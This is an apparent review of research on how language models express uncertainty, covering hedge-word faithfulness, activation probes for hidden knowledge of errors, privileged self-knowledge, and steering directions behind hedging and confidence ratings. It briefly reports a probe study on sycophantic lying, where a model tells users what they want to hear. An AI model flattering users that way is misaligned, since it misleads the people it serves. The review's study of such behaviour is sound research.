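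The result for likelihood matters more for hedging, because a faithful answer needs phrases such as "very likely". GPT-5.4 could match such phrases to probabilities almost perfectly when given the probabilities. If a model that can do this still hedges its own answers badly, it is probably not because it misunderstands the phrases.

### Could a model use hedges in a sense of its own?

Faithfulness scores rely on the ordinary meanings of hedges, so they could miss a model that uses hedges consistently but with different meanings. For example, a model might always use "perhaps" for answers it is nearly sure of and "possibly" for answers it doubts.

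Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this possibility. They took each phrase to mean whatever confidence the model usually has when it uses that phrase:

> marker internal confidence = average confidence in the sentences that contain the phrase

Suppose a model uses "probably" in four answers about films, and repeated sampling gives its confidence in them as 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The marker internal confidence of "probably" in film questions is then the average, 0.75, and a reader who knew this could take the word to mean 0.75. If the model then uses "probably" in two new film answers with confidences of 0.85 and 0.65, the reader's estimate is off by 0.1 each time, and if it uses the word in science answers with a confidence of 0.95, the estimate is off by 0.2.

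The hedges would form a private vocabulary only if these errors stayed small across subjects and different phrases stood for clearly different levels of confidence. If the phrases all stood for about the same level, the translation could be accurate but wouldn't help a reader tell when the model is less sure.

Liu and Cohan calculated the values for 13 models on 11 datasets. They left out phrases that a model used fewer than ten times and sentences with more than one hedge. They treated sentences without a hedge as a separate category.

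The values were fairly stable within a dataset but less so across datasets. When the researchers calculated them on one set of questions and applied them to new questions from the same dataset, the average error was between 0.08 and 0.16. When they applied the values to a different dataset, it was between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, the error rose from 0.11 to 0.26.

The error rose less for a few models. It went from 0.11 to 0.13 for Qwen3 32B and from 0.08 to 0.12 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But a small error is easy to achieve when every phrase stands for about the same confidence. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the standard deviation of the phrases' values was only about 8% of their average, so guessing the same number for every phrase would have given nearly as small an error.

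The values for Qwen3 32B show how much the meaning of a hedge can depend on the subject:

| Phrase | PopQA (obscure people and works) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| probably | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| likely | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.96 |
| presumably | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.99 |
| apparently | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.93 |
| might | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| possibly | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

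When this model wrote "possibly" in a science answer, it was on average more confident in the answer than when it wrote "probably" about an obscure film. A reader could allow for this by knowing the model's usual confidence behind each phrase in each subject, but few readers will. The pattern also suggests that this confidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In several models, the confidence behind a given phrase tended to be higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, with correlations above 0.6.

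The confidence behind different phrases also differed little within a dataset. On PopQA, the gap between "probably" and "possibly" was 0.16, while the confidence behind "probably" had a standard deviation of 0.18. A reader who saw "probably" in one answer and "possibly" in another could not safely conclude that the model was surer of the first.

The phrases' values were bunched together in every model, with a standard deviation between 0.08 and 0.29 times their average. Liu and Cohan note that the models' confidence generally covered the whole range from 0 to 1 within a task, so there were differences for the hedges to express. Larger models tended to have smaller errors, but their phrases were bunched more tightly. When the researchers told four models that they had excellent awareness of their own confidence, a method that raises the usual faithfulness scores, the values moved even closer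 together.

### What the ranking of phrases shows

Liu and Cohan ranked each model's phrases by confidence and compared the rankings between pairs of datasets. The rank correlations were high for most models, including 0.88 for Qwen3 32B and 0.83 for GPT-5. This seems at first to favour a private vocabulary, since readers could at least learn which of a model's hedges are stronger if their order were the same on every dataset.

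These rankings included the sentences without a hedge. When the researchers removed those sentences, the correlation fell for 11 of the 13 models. It fell to 0.27 for Qwen3 32B, to 0.33 for GPT-5, and from 0.76 to 0.03 for Gemini 3 Flash. It stayed almost the same for Qwen3 1.7B, at 0.78, and rose from 0.68 to 0.80 for Llama 3.3 70B.

The table of phrases shows how this can happen. "Might" ranks fifth of the six hedges on PopQA but first on SimpleQA, and the rank correlation between the two datasets is only 0.09. If unhedged sentences ranked first on both, adding them as a seventh category would raise the correlation to 0.43, even though the order of the hedges would be no more consistent. However, the hedges rank in much the same order on PopQA and SciQ.

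A hedged sentence usually comes with lower confidence than an unhedged one from the same model on the same kind of question, but knowing which common hedge the model used adds little information about its confidence. Even the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences has exceptions. On science questions, GPT-5's average confidence was higher in sentences with "most likely" (0.81) than in sentences without a hedge (0.74).

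In the larger models, the values formed several clusters within their narrow range, which Liu and Cohan take as evidence of a few broad levels of uncertainty. Open admissions of doubt seem to be more informative than the word "likely". On PopQA, GPT-5's average confidence was 0.81 when it wrote "likely" but 0.26 when it wrote that it was "not completely sure". Liu and Cohan suggest that models may use the milder phrases automatically and use the stronger ones only when they are really unsure.

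A hedge can still mislead in individual cases. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who wrote the first episode of *Lost*, although its confidence in the answer was 0.80. Qwen3 32B wrote that it was "uncertain" that Veselin Vujović was born in Belgrade, although none of its repeated answers contradicted that birthplace.

If hedges followed a private code, another model might be able to learn it. *Pinocchio* (2026) describes a calibrator, a second model that estimates whether a language model's response is correct from the wording of the response and the difficulty of the question. Removing the hedge words from every response changed the calibrator's AUROC by only 0.0015, and inserting extra ones lowered it by 0.0185. So the calibrator found useful cues in the text, but it got almost none of its accuracy from the hedges. This evidence is limited, because removing hedges would also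 change little if the responses contained few of them. The experiment also concerns correctness, not faithfulness.

### Short answers and requests to hedge

Most of these results come from conditions that differ from ordinary use. The questions usually have one short answer, and the prompts ask for brevity. Liu and colleagues limited responses to 250 tokens. Liu and Cohan limited most of theirs to 256 and switched off written reasoning where they could. A long answer to an open question contains many claims of different kinds, and a model may be sure of some and unsure of others.

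The requests to hedge matter at least as much. Liu and Cohan told models to express their uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer", to use no more than one hedge per sentence, and to give only the hedged answer. A model that left a sentence unhedged was therefore departing from its instructions, and it may do that mainly when it is very sure. In ordinary short answers, where models hardly ever hedge, an unhedged sentence is much weaker evidence of confidence.

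Evidence on unprompted hedges is scarcer and older. In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) counted the hedge words in answers from Llama 2 models that had not been prompted to hedge. In the versions with preference training, the count separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.53, close to chance. Semantic entropy reached 0.69 on the same five datasets. On one dataset, which had conversational questions about a passage of text, the AUROC for hedge words was 0.43, meaning that hedge words were slightly more common in right answers.

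The count of hedge words worked much better for detecting unanswerable questions. Tomani and colleagues gave the models questions that have no answer, such as what colour of iPhone Einstein preferred, mixed with similar questions that do. The count separated the two kinds with an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.60 for semantic entropy. A filter based on it caught nearly half of the unanswerable questions while wrongly rejecting 10% of the answerable ones. Preference training seems to have helped, since the AUROC for the base models was 0.69.

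Hedges marked unanswerable questions better than repeated sampling did, but they barely distinguished the model's right answers from its wrong ones. An unanswerable question often contains a clue, such as a gadget that didn't exist during the lifetime of the person it asks about, and a model could learn to hedge in response to such clues without using any estimate of its own confidence. An ordinary question about an obscure film has no such clue, so a useful hedge there depends much more on how well the model can estimate whether it has the right answer.

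## Can uncertainty be read from a model's activations when its text does not show it?

A model that hedges badly may have no internal sign of which answers are doubtful, or it may have one that never affects its wording. Researchers usually look for such a sign by training a probe, a simple classifier that predicts some property of a text from the model's activations.

Even when the text gives no warning, probes of a model's activations can often predict better than chance whether an answer is wrong or whether a medical claim rests on weak evidence. But the wording of the claim or the model's output probabilities often predict the same things about as well, which weakens the case that a successful probe has detected hidden doubt.

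### How researchers build and test a probe

Suppose researchers want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true medical claims from false ones. They collect several thousand claims that experts have labelled true or false and run each one through the model, without changing the model. They save the activations at one layer for the claim's last token, because by then the model has processed the whole claim. This gives them perhaps 4,000 numbers per claim.

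The probe is usually a logistic regression. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

> probability that the claim is true = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))

If a claim had only two activations, 2.0 and −1.0, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5 and a constant of −1, the total would be 1.5 and the probability 0.82. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. Researchers often call the list of weights a direction, because it defines a line in activation space along which claims range from false to true.

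A probe can have thousands of weights, enough to fit quirks specific to its training claims, so researchers test it on claims it has not seen. Splitting the claims at random may not be strict enough, because near-copies of a claim can end up in both the training and test sets. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, trained probes to detect a planted mistake in a chain of arithmetic. In one check, they kept all versions of a problem in the same set. In another, they trained on four kinds of mistake and tested on a fifth.

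Careful researchers also choose which layer to probe using separate claims from those used to test the probe, since the best of 30 layers will score well partly by luck. Retraining the probe on shuffled labels shows what it would score by chance.

A probe may succeed only because true and false claims use different words, which the activations encode. This explanation is the hardest to rule out. To test it, researchers train a second classifier on the text alone, for example on counts of words and phrases.

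*Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that passed this check when predicting which capabilities a user's request called for. On ordinary requests, a probe on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model got every label right 94% of the time, compared with 83% for word counts. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probe fell to 60% and the word counts to 39%. The probe used more than the word counts could capture, but its 34-point drop suggests that it also relied on familiar wording.

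### Grading clinical evidence

In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) used probes to study something close to evidential fit. A medical recommendation backed by several large trials deserves more weight than one based on a single small study. Tayebi Arasteh examined whether a model's activations reflect that difference and whether the model can state it.

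The study compiled 45,134 clinical claims from public sources, of which 20,611 had an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. It covered 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, including medical and reasoning models. For each model, a probe predicted the grade from the activations at the claim's last token. In a separate test, the model had to state one of the four grades.

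The probes did better than chance in every model, with a median AUROC of 0.718 and a range of 0.695 to 0.757. Their median accuracy was 47%, compared with 25% for random choice. The stated grades were no better than guessing. Six models gave no usable grades without examples, and the other 16 had a median accuracy of 22%. Adding eight worked examples to the prompt did not help.

The difference in accuracy is less impressive than it looks. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so a classifier that always answered "low" would have scored 48.5%, slightly more than the typical probe. The probes could learn how common each grade was from 14,425 training claims, whereas the models were given at most two examples of each grade.

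Rank correlations are a fairer test because they don't reward a classifier for always choosing the most common grade. The median correlation with the true grades was 0.34 for the probes' scores, compared with −0.03 for the models' stated grades without examples and 0.08 with them. The probes therefore recovered some of the order of the grades, while the models' own answers showed almost none of it.

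The models may have had little chance of knowing the grades. About 96% of the graded claims came from Trialstreamer, a database of reports on randomised trials. The study ranked these trials by a risk-of-bias score and divided the ranking into three bands. But the models saw only a short statement of each trial's findings, which may contain little information about how well the researchers ran it. The models' poor grading may reflect missing information more than a failure to express what they knew.

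### What the clinical probes were detecting

The study's controls suggest that the probes mostly relied on vocabulary.

| How the evidence grade was predicted | AUROC × 100 |
|---|---|
| Word statistics of the claim, without a language model | 78.9 |
| Activations (median of 22 models) | 71.8 |
| Activations, within a single source of claims | 59.9 |
| Activations, on clinical topics left out of training | 58.0 |
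| Activations, on a grading framework left out of training | 52.0 |

Word statistics predicted the grade better than the activations of any model. Adding the activations to the word-based score worsened prediction by an average of 5.6 points and improved it for no model. After Tayebi Arasteh controlled for the word-based score, the activation probes' correlation with the true grade was only 0.11 and was not statistically significant in any model. The probes still beat a classifier based on claim length, hedge words and word frequency by 11 points, so their signal reflected more than length or caution.

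The probes also did not generalize to new grading frameworks. The claims' grades came from three frameworks, one for preventive care, one for community health programmes, and a set of bands for individual trials. A probe trained on two of them and tested on the third scored 52.0, slightly below the 53.1 it got with shuffled labels. If the models had a general representation of evidence strength, a probe should have been able to use it under all three.

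Results for new topics ranged from 39 for excessive alcohol use to 100 for cardiovascular disease. The highest scores came from topics whose claims shared a single source and pattern of grades, so a probe could score well by detecting a claim's source.

The probes may also have missed some information. Extra inputs should not make an ideal classifier worse, so the drop from adding activations suggests that the probes overfitted their training claims. Larger models have more activations per token, which makes overfitting easier. This could help explain why the smallest Qwen3 model gave the best result, 75.7, while the 14-billion-parameter version scored 70.4. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the difference to small models staying closer to surface word patterns, which a linear probe can pick up easily.

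A probe trained to flag claims with low or very low grades reached 69.2. In the study, an ordinary text classifier did about as well, so a hospital could use one to screen claims without access to a model's activations.

### Recall and truth

A probe that predicts whether answers are correct may be detecting something that usually accompanies truth. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that activations mainly show whether a model is recalling something about the question's subject. A model that knows nothing about a woman named Brenda Johnston might guess that she was born in Portland. It might also answer that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because his name often appears with that city. Both answers are false, but the model reaches the second much as it would recall a fact.

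To separate these kinds of error, the researchers blocked information from passing from the subject's name to the end of the prompt. If the model's predictions changed a lot, they concluded that its answer had depended on an association with the name. They classified 16% of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 wrong answers this way.

The table shows how well different signals separated each kind of error from correct answers in this model.

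| Signal | AUROC for guesses without an association | AUROC for errors based on an association |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Activations at the subject's name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The probes worked well on guesses but much less well on errors based on an association. The answer's probability was useless for detecting these errors. Comparing repeated answers also worked poorly on them, so they probably overlap with the self-consistent errors that repeated sampling misses. Association-based errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects but only 1% of answers about the least popular.

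How well truth probes work also depends on their training data. *Language Models Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2025) found that activations contain information about whether an answer is correct, but that probes carried over only between tasks that needed similar skills. *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* (Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues, 2025) built more realistic tests from model-generated sentences. It only partly confirmed the earlier findings and found that generalising to such text remained difficult.

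Training a probe on more varied examples can help it work across more cases. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model transferred well among five types of truth but did not detect sycophantic lying, in which the model tells users what they want to hear. A probe trained on all the types together did well on every dataset. This suggests that one direction in the activations can cover many cases, but that training on a narrow set of examples may not find it.

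### Do models know more than they express?

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed case that models have hidden knowledge. It pairs each correct answer with incorrect ones, and defines a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of these pairs in which a given score ranks the correct answer higher. Knowledge is hidden if a score based on the model's activations ranks more pairs correctly than any score based on its output probabilities.

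One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine. The table shows three scores for six possible answers from Gemma 2 9B. The middle column gives the probability that the model answers "True" when asked whether that answer is correct.

| Answer | Probability of writing it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
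| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Pairs ranked correctly** | **3 of 8** | **5 of 8** | **8 of 8** |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe gives that answer one of the lowest scores. If the model could use the same information when writing, it would have reason to hedge or change its answer.

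The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the correct one if it was missing. The training and test questions had no names in common, so the probe could not simply learn the facts. On average, the probe ranked answers 40% better, in relative terms, than the best output score. The advantage was 57% for Gemma, 48% for Mistral and 14% for Llama. In a smaller test of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it was 12.5%.

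In about 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every alternative even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised average accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%, while choosing the answer with the highest output probability gave 22.3%.

The size of the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found also depends on which output scores they compared with the probe. Llama's gap was small because the probability of "True" ranked its answers better than the other output scores, which are based on the probability of writing each answer. The probe beat those other scores by a considerably larger margin.

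### Knowledge behind a bad threshold

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that a model's knowledge can look hidden when its output is used poorly. They asked a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, and the other half each differed from a valid conclusion in one detail. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right on half. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96.

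However, most of that information was also in the model's output. The output score for "yes" was always higher than the score for "no", but usually by more when the conclusion was valid. Without any probe, this difference distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. When the researchers required a larger difference before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had about the same effect.

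The probe's remaining advantage shrank in larger models. In the model with 8 billion parameters, the AUROC was 0.989 for the probe and 0.980 for the output scores.

The same comparison can distinguish knowledge that a model has but does not express from knowledge that it lacks. The researchers gave the 0.6-billion-parameter model a list of moves on a grid and asked whether a stated end point was right. On paths of two or three steps, the probe reached 0.70, compared with 0.59 for the output scores, so some of the information in the activations did not reach the output. On paths of four to six steps, neither the probe (0.58) nor the output scores (0.54) did much better than chance, so there was little knowledge to find.

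Gekhman and colleagues measured only how answers to the same question ranked. A bad threshold cannot explain their results, because adding the same amount to every score would not change the ranking. The gap they found is evidence that the activations contain information missing from the output scores they tried, but the size of the gap varies by model and task.

When a model writes freely, its text may show that its answer is wrong. Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions and tried to predict which were correct. For a 4-billion-parameter model, predictions from ten simple features of the visible answer, such as its length and completeness, reached an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for predictions from the activations. The models often failed by writing fragments, which a reader could see without a probe.

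Probes look stronger when compared with the model's stated confidence. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe on a forecasting model had a calibration error of 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the model's stated probabilities. On questions from a sports source outside its training data, the errors were 0.064 and 0.178. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that probes beat stated confidence in three subject areas, with the clearest signal in the middle layers.

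Part of a probe's advantage over the model's stated confidence may come from how the probe is trained. A probe fitted to right and wrong answers learns how often the model is right, which corrects any general overconfidence. Researchers could correct the stated numbers in a similar way. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), activations predicted correct answers with an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 for a calibrated confidence measure.

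### Does a model have privileged knowledge of its own errors?

A probe on a model's activations might predict the model's errors only by detecting hard questions. In that case, a probe on another model's activations for the same questions should predict those errors just as well. If the model's own activations predict them better, the model has what researchers call privileged knowledge, meaning information about itself that an outside observer lacks.

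In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) tested this with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether each model would answer correctly. One probe used the model's own activations, and others used activations from the other language models or from a model built to represent the meaning of text.

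On the full test sets, a model's own activations did not generally predict its errors better than other models' activations did. Gemma's activations best predicted its own errors on factual questions, but they were also usually the best outside predictor of the other two models' errors. Gemma's activations therefore seem to contain better information about questions in general.

The models were right or wrong together on roughly 80% of factual questions and 75% of math problems, which could hide any privileged knowledge a model has about its own errors. The researchers therefore looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On these factual questions, each model's own activations predicted its errors better than another model's did, in all nine combinations of model and dataset. The advantage was close to zero in the early layers and grew in the later ones, as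 expected if it depended on whether the model had retrieved a fact. On math problems, no layer showed a consistent advantage.

In an analysis that also included a larger Qwen model, the advantage on factual questions was only 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC for the three original models. The published figures imply that these models' own activations gave an AUROC of about 0.50 to 0.57 on those questions, little better than chance.

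The choice of questions also puts the other model at a disadvantage. If its activations indicate whether its own answer will be correct, that signal gives the wrong prediction about the first model whenever the two disagree. The gap is still evidence that activations contain something specific to each model, but it does not mean that a model can predict its own errors well.

*Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether models have privileged knowledge of themselves, using what they write. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how each model's behaviour would change if a prompt were different. A model trained on data about itself predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data.

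### When a signal is present but unused

A successful probe shows that a simple formula can recover some information from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information when it writes. In Goel and colleagues' arithmetic problems, probes detected a planted mistake with an AUROC above 0.98 in every model, but the same probes were close to chance at predicting whether the mistake would lead to a wrong final answer. The researchers had trained them to detect mistakes, so a probe trained on final answers might do better. When the models rated their own confidence, they mostly chose one of two extreme values, and their error rates were about the same at both.

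A probe can also find a direction that the model does not use in its computation. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) explains that in a limited sample, even an unused direction correlates slightly with the labels by chance. A probe that combines thousands of numbers can exploit such correlations unless its training penalises large weights.

To find out whether a model uses the information a probe finds in its activations, researchers have to intervene on those activations. One method, which *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) traces to Elazar and colleagues (2021), removes that information and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The 2021 work found that the information a probe recovers most accurately is not necessarily the most important for the model's task. In the clinical study, adding the evidence-grade direction to a model's activations changed its stated certainty no more than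 adding a random direction did.

Information that affects a model's answers may not affect its hedges. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026), one probe predicted a model's accuracy and another predicted its stated confidence, but the two probes relied on almost unrelated directions in the model's activations.

A model that fails to report something under one prompt may still be able to report it. The small model that always answered "yes" gave much better answers after seeing four examples, and Tayebi Arasteh notes that other prompts or some further training might improve the stated evidence grades.

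## What inside a model produces a hedge or a stated confidence?

Researchers change a model's activations and check whether its wording changes to find out what makes it write "probably". They have found a direction in the activations that raises or lowers hedging. They have also found that the model stores an estimate of its confidence just after answering and uses it if later asked for a rating. Hedging is only loosely related to how much the model's answers vary when it is asked the same question repeatedly. The ratings predict whether the model will keep its answer better than they predict whether the answer is right.

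### A direction that controls hedging

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (Ji, Yu et al., 2025) studied hedging in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. The models answered factual questions under a prompt that invited them to express uncertainty, and a larger Llama model scored how doubtful the answers sounded.

The researchers then took the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers and recorded the activations at the last token of each question. They averaged each group and subtracted one average from the other. If each activation had only two numbers, and the averages were (3, 1) for the doubtful group and (1, 1) for the plain group, the difference would be (2, 0). Scaled to a length of 1, it gives the direction (1, 0). Ji and colleagues found such a direction at each layer and added a multiple of it while the model was answering:

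> new activation = old activation + strength × direction

In all three models, adding the direction made the answers sound more doubtful, and subtracting it made them sound surer. A direction found with one set of questions also worked on two other sets.

These activations come from before the first word of the answer, so they partly predict how doubtful the answer will sound. But the doubt score also counts "I don't know" as strong doubt, and the models rarely hedged without refusing outright. The direction may therefore separate refusals from answers as much as it separates hedged answers from unhedged ones.

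A direction that controls hedging could still be faithful if the model's uncertainty determined how far its activations moved along it. Ji and colleagues found that the two were only loosely linked. Averaged over three question sets, the correlation between the doubt score and semantic entropy was 0.34 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.28 in Mistral, 0.32 in Qwen and 0.60 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama.

Refusals explain part of the mismatch. When a model consistently refuses a question, its semantic entropy is low, which suggests certainty, but its refusals get a high doubt score. The smaller Llama refused 43% of the PopQA questions about obscure subjects, and the correlation between the two measures was 0.05. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, it refused 5% and the correlation was 0.59. The average correlation of 0.34 therefore probably understates how well its hedges follow its uncertainty when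 it does answer.

### Using the direction to add missing hedges

Ji and colleagues also used the direction to add missing hedges. When a detector flagged an answer as probably false, they steered the model towards doubt by an amount that depended on how far its semantic entropy exceeded its doubt score. They did not steer if the wording already sounded doubtful enough, so the method cannot remove needless hedges.

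The table shows the percentage of questions with each outcome before and after the repair, averaged over the three sets.

| Model | False and confident | False but hedged | Refused | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 → 22.3 | about 0 → 3.4 | 19.1 → 27.9 | 48.5 → 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 → 29.1 | about 0 → 6.3 | 7.8 → 21.2 | 45.3 → 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 → 34.6 | about 0 → 8.5 | 16.2 → 22.1 | 35.7 → 34.9 |
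| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 → 23.5 | about 0 → 3.5 | 6.1 → 10.1 | 64.1 → 62.9 |

In the smaller Llama, the repair reduced confident false answers by 10.1 percentage points but increased hedged false answers by only 3.4. Most of the rest became refusals, and correct answers also fell by 2.1 points. The repair mainly made this model refuse more often, although in Qwen it produced more new hedges than new refusals.

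Part of the improvement did not depend on the direction. When the researchers disturbed the flagged answers with random vectors of similar strength, the smaller Llama's confident false answers fell from 32.4% to 28.0%, a little under half of the improvement from the real direction.

### Certainty as the default

*Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi, 2026) offers an explanation of why models so often leave out hedges. The researchers gave Qwen3 4B short puzzles in which a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. If the puzzle rules out red and white, the pencil is in the blue box, but if it rules out only white, the pencil might be there. The model had to complete a sentence about the pencil, answer with the option of "I don't know", or rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

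The researchers broke down the model's computation with a transcoder, a second network that rewrites part of that computation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They looked for features that were more active in the uncertain puzzles and pushed the next word towards "might" or "could". When they suppressed the top 20, the share of uncertain puzzles that the model answered with suitable doubt fell from 99% to 0%. When they suppressed the top 20 features for certainty, the model still answered every certain puzzle plainly.

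Mazzaccara and colleagues conclude that this model uses unhedged wording by default and hedges only when a small group of features overrides that default. If those features are too weakly active, the model writes "is". Boosting them corrected 32 of the 34 puzzles in which the model had wrongly expressed certainty.

The same boost turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", so hedging and refusing share some internal mechanisms. But it brought only 1 of 241 overconfident ratings below 5. The model rated its confidence as 5 in 80% of the uncertain puzzles, usually giving that rating a probability close to 1, which left the features little room to change it. Some of those ratings may also mean that the model was sure the puzzle had no definite answer.

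In these puzzles the text itself shows that the answer is open, so the experiment does not explain how a model comes to hedge when only its own knowledge is in doubt.

### Confidence stored after the answer

A model asked to rate an answer could work out its confidence when asked, or it could retrieve an estimate it formed earlier. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B. Their prompt contained a question, the model's own short answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating.

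The line break is the important position because it comes before the request for a rating. A token's activations depend only on the text up to that token, so the activations at the line break cannot reflect the request. If changing them changes the rating, the model must already have formed something like an estimate of confidence by that point.

The researchers ran several experiments on the activations at the line break:

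- **Steering.** They added a direction that separated high ratings from low ones. This raised or lowered the rating, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, steering worked best later, at layers 30 to 35. At the token just after the line break, it did nothing.
- **Patching.** They replaced the activations of the answer's tokens with averages from other questions, which sent the rating to the lowest level. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone brought part of the rating back.
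- **Ablation.** They left the answer intact but replaced the activations at the line break with an average. This partly disrupted the rating.
- **Swaps.** They took the activations at the line break after a low-confidence answer and put them into a run with a high-confidence answer. The rating fell, although the question and answer had not changed. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar ratings had much less effect.

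The swaps are the strongest evidence that the line break holds the model's confidence. If it held only facts about the answer, swapping in the line break from another question should not transfer that question's rating.

To trace the information's route, the researchers blocked certain tokens from drawing on others. Blocking the final colon from drawing on the question and answer had no more effect than a control, so the model was not reassessing the answer when it gave its rating. With a short prompt, blocking the colon from drawing on the line break changed about 21% of ratings, versus about 10% for the control. With the original prompt, the same block had no special effect, perhaps because the information could travel through the hundred or so tokens in between.

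The stored estimate contained more than token probability. Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained 10% of the variation in the ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. Steering just before the answer, where the model chooses its first word, did not change the ratings. Kumaran and colleagues infer that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question after writing it.

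Even with this extra information, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than average token probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. So at least some of the extra information must be about something other than correctness.

The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But in Magistral, ablating the line break alone had little effect, apparently because the written reasoning contained other copies of the information.

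### Readiness to commit

The additional information may be what Kumaran described in June 2026, a model's readiness to stand by its answer. The models in his study gave their ratings before they were told they would have to choose whether to pass an answer on to a user or withhold it, so they could not have adjusted the ratings to fit that choice.

The ratings predicted this choice better than they predicted correctness, but that alone doesn't show that they measure anything besides the chance of being correct. Suppose a model's ratings are perfectly calibrated and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and it withholds every answer rated below 0.5. The ratings then predict its choices perfectly, with an AUROC of 1. But some answers rated 0.8 are wrong and some rated 0.3 are right, so the AUROC for correctness is only 0.83. The gap of 0.17 is larger than the median gap Kumaran found in models without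 written reasoning, even though these ratings only estimate the chance that an answer is correct.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probability could predict, leaving a residual. If answers with a token probability of 0.7 usually get a rating of 0.80, and one of them gets 0.95, its residual is 0.15. He used token probability as a stand-in for the model's evidence about the answer because it best predicted correctness in these models. He reasoned that if the ratings contained only that evidence plus random reporting noise, the residuals should predict nothing.

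| What remained | AUROC for the later choice | AUROC for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Rating, after removing what token probability predicts | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Token probability, after removing what the rating predicts | 0.63 | 0.69 |

The residual ratings predicted whether the model would stand by its answer, but they did no better than chance at predicting whether the answer was right. The residual token probability predicted both. These results are medians over four models and two sets of questions.

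Kumaran interprets the residual as a readiness to commit that is separate from evidence about the truth. But an ordinary mistake could produce the same pattern. If a model wrongly judges some of its answers to be correct, it will rate them highly and also pass them on, so the mistaken judgement will predict its choices without predicting the truth. Kumaran accepts that an estimate can be far from the truth and still count as confidence. Under either interpretation, the residual is better evidence of what the model will do with an answer than of whether the answer is true.

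Activations in Gemma 4 31B showed the same split. Just after the model answered, and before it had seen the option to withhold, a probe predicted with an AUROC of 0.94 whether the model would later withhold its answer. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes used almost unrelated directions. At the end of the question, before the model answered, the AUROCs were 0.68 and 0.53 respectively, so most of the information about the later choice appeared only after the answer.

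Steering showed that the model uses some of this information. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* had already found that steering Gemma 3 27B towards low confidence made it decline more questions. In Gemma 4, Kumaran isolated the part of the rating direction that was unrelated to token probability. Steering towards low confidence along this part made the model withhold more answers. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model withheld few answers to begin with.

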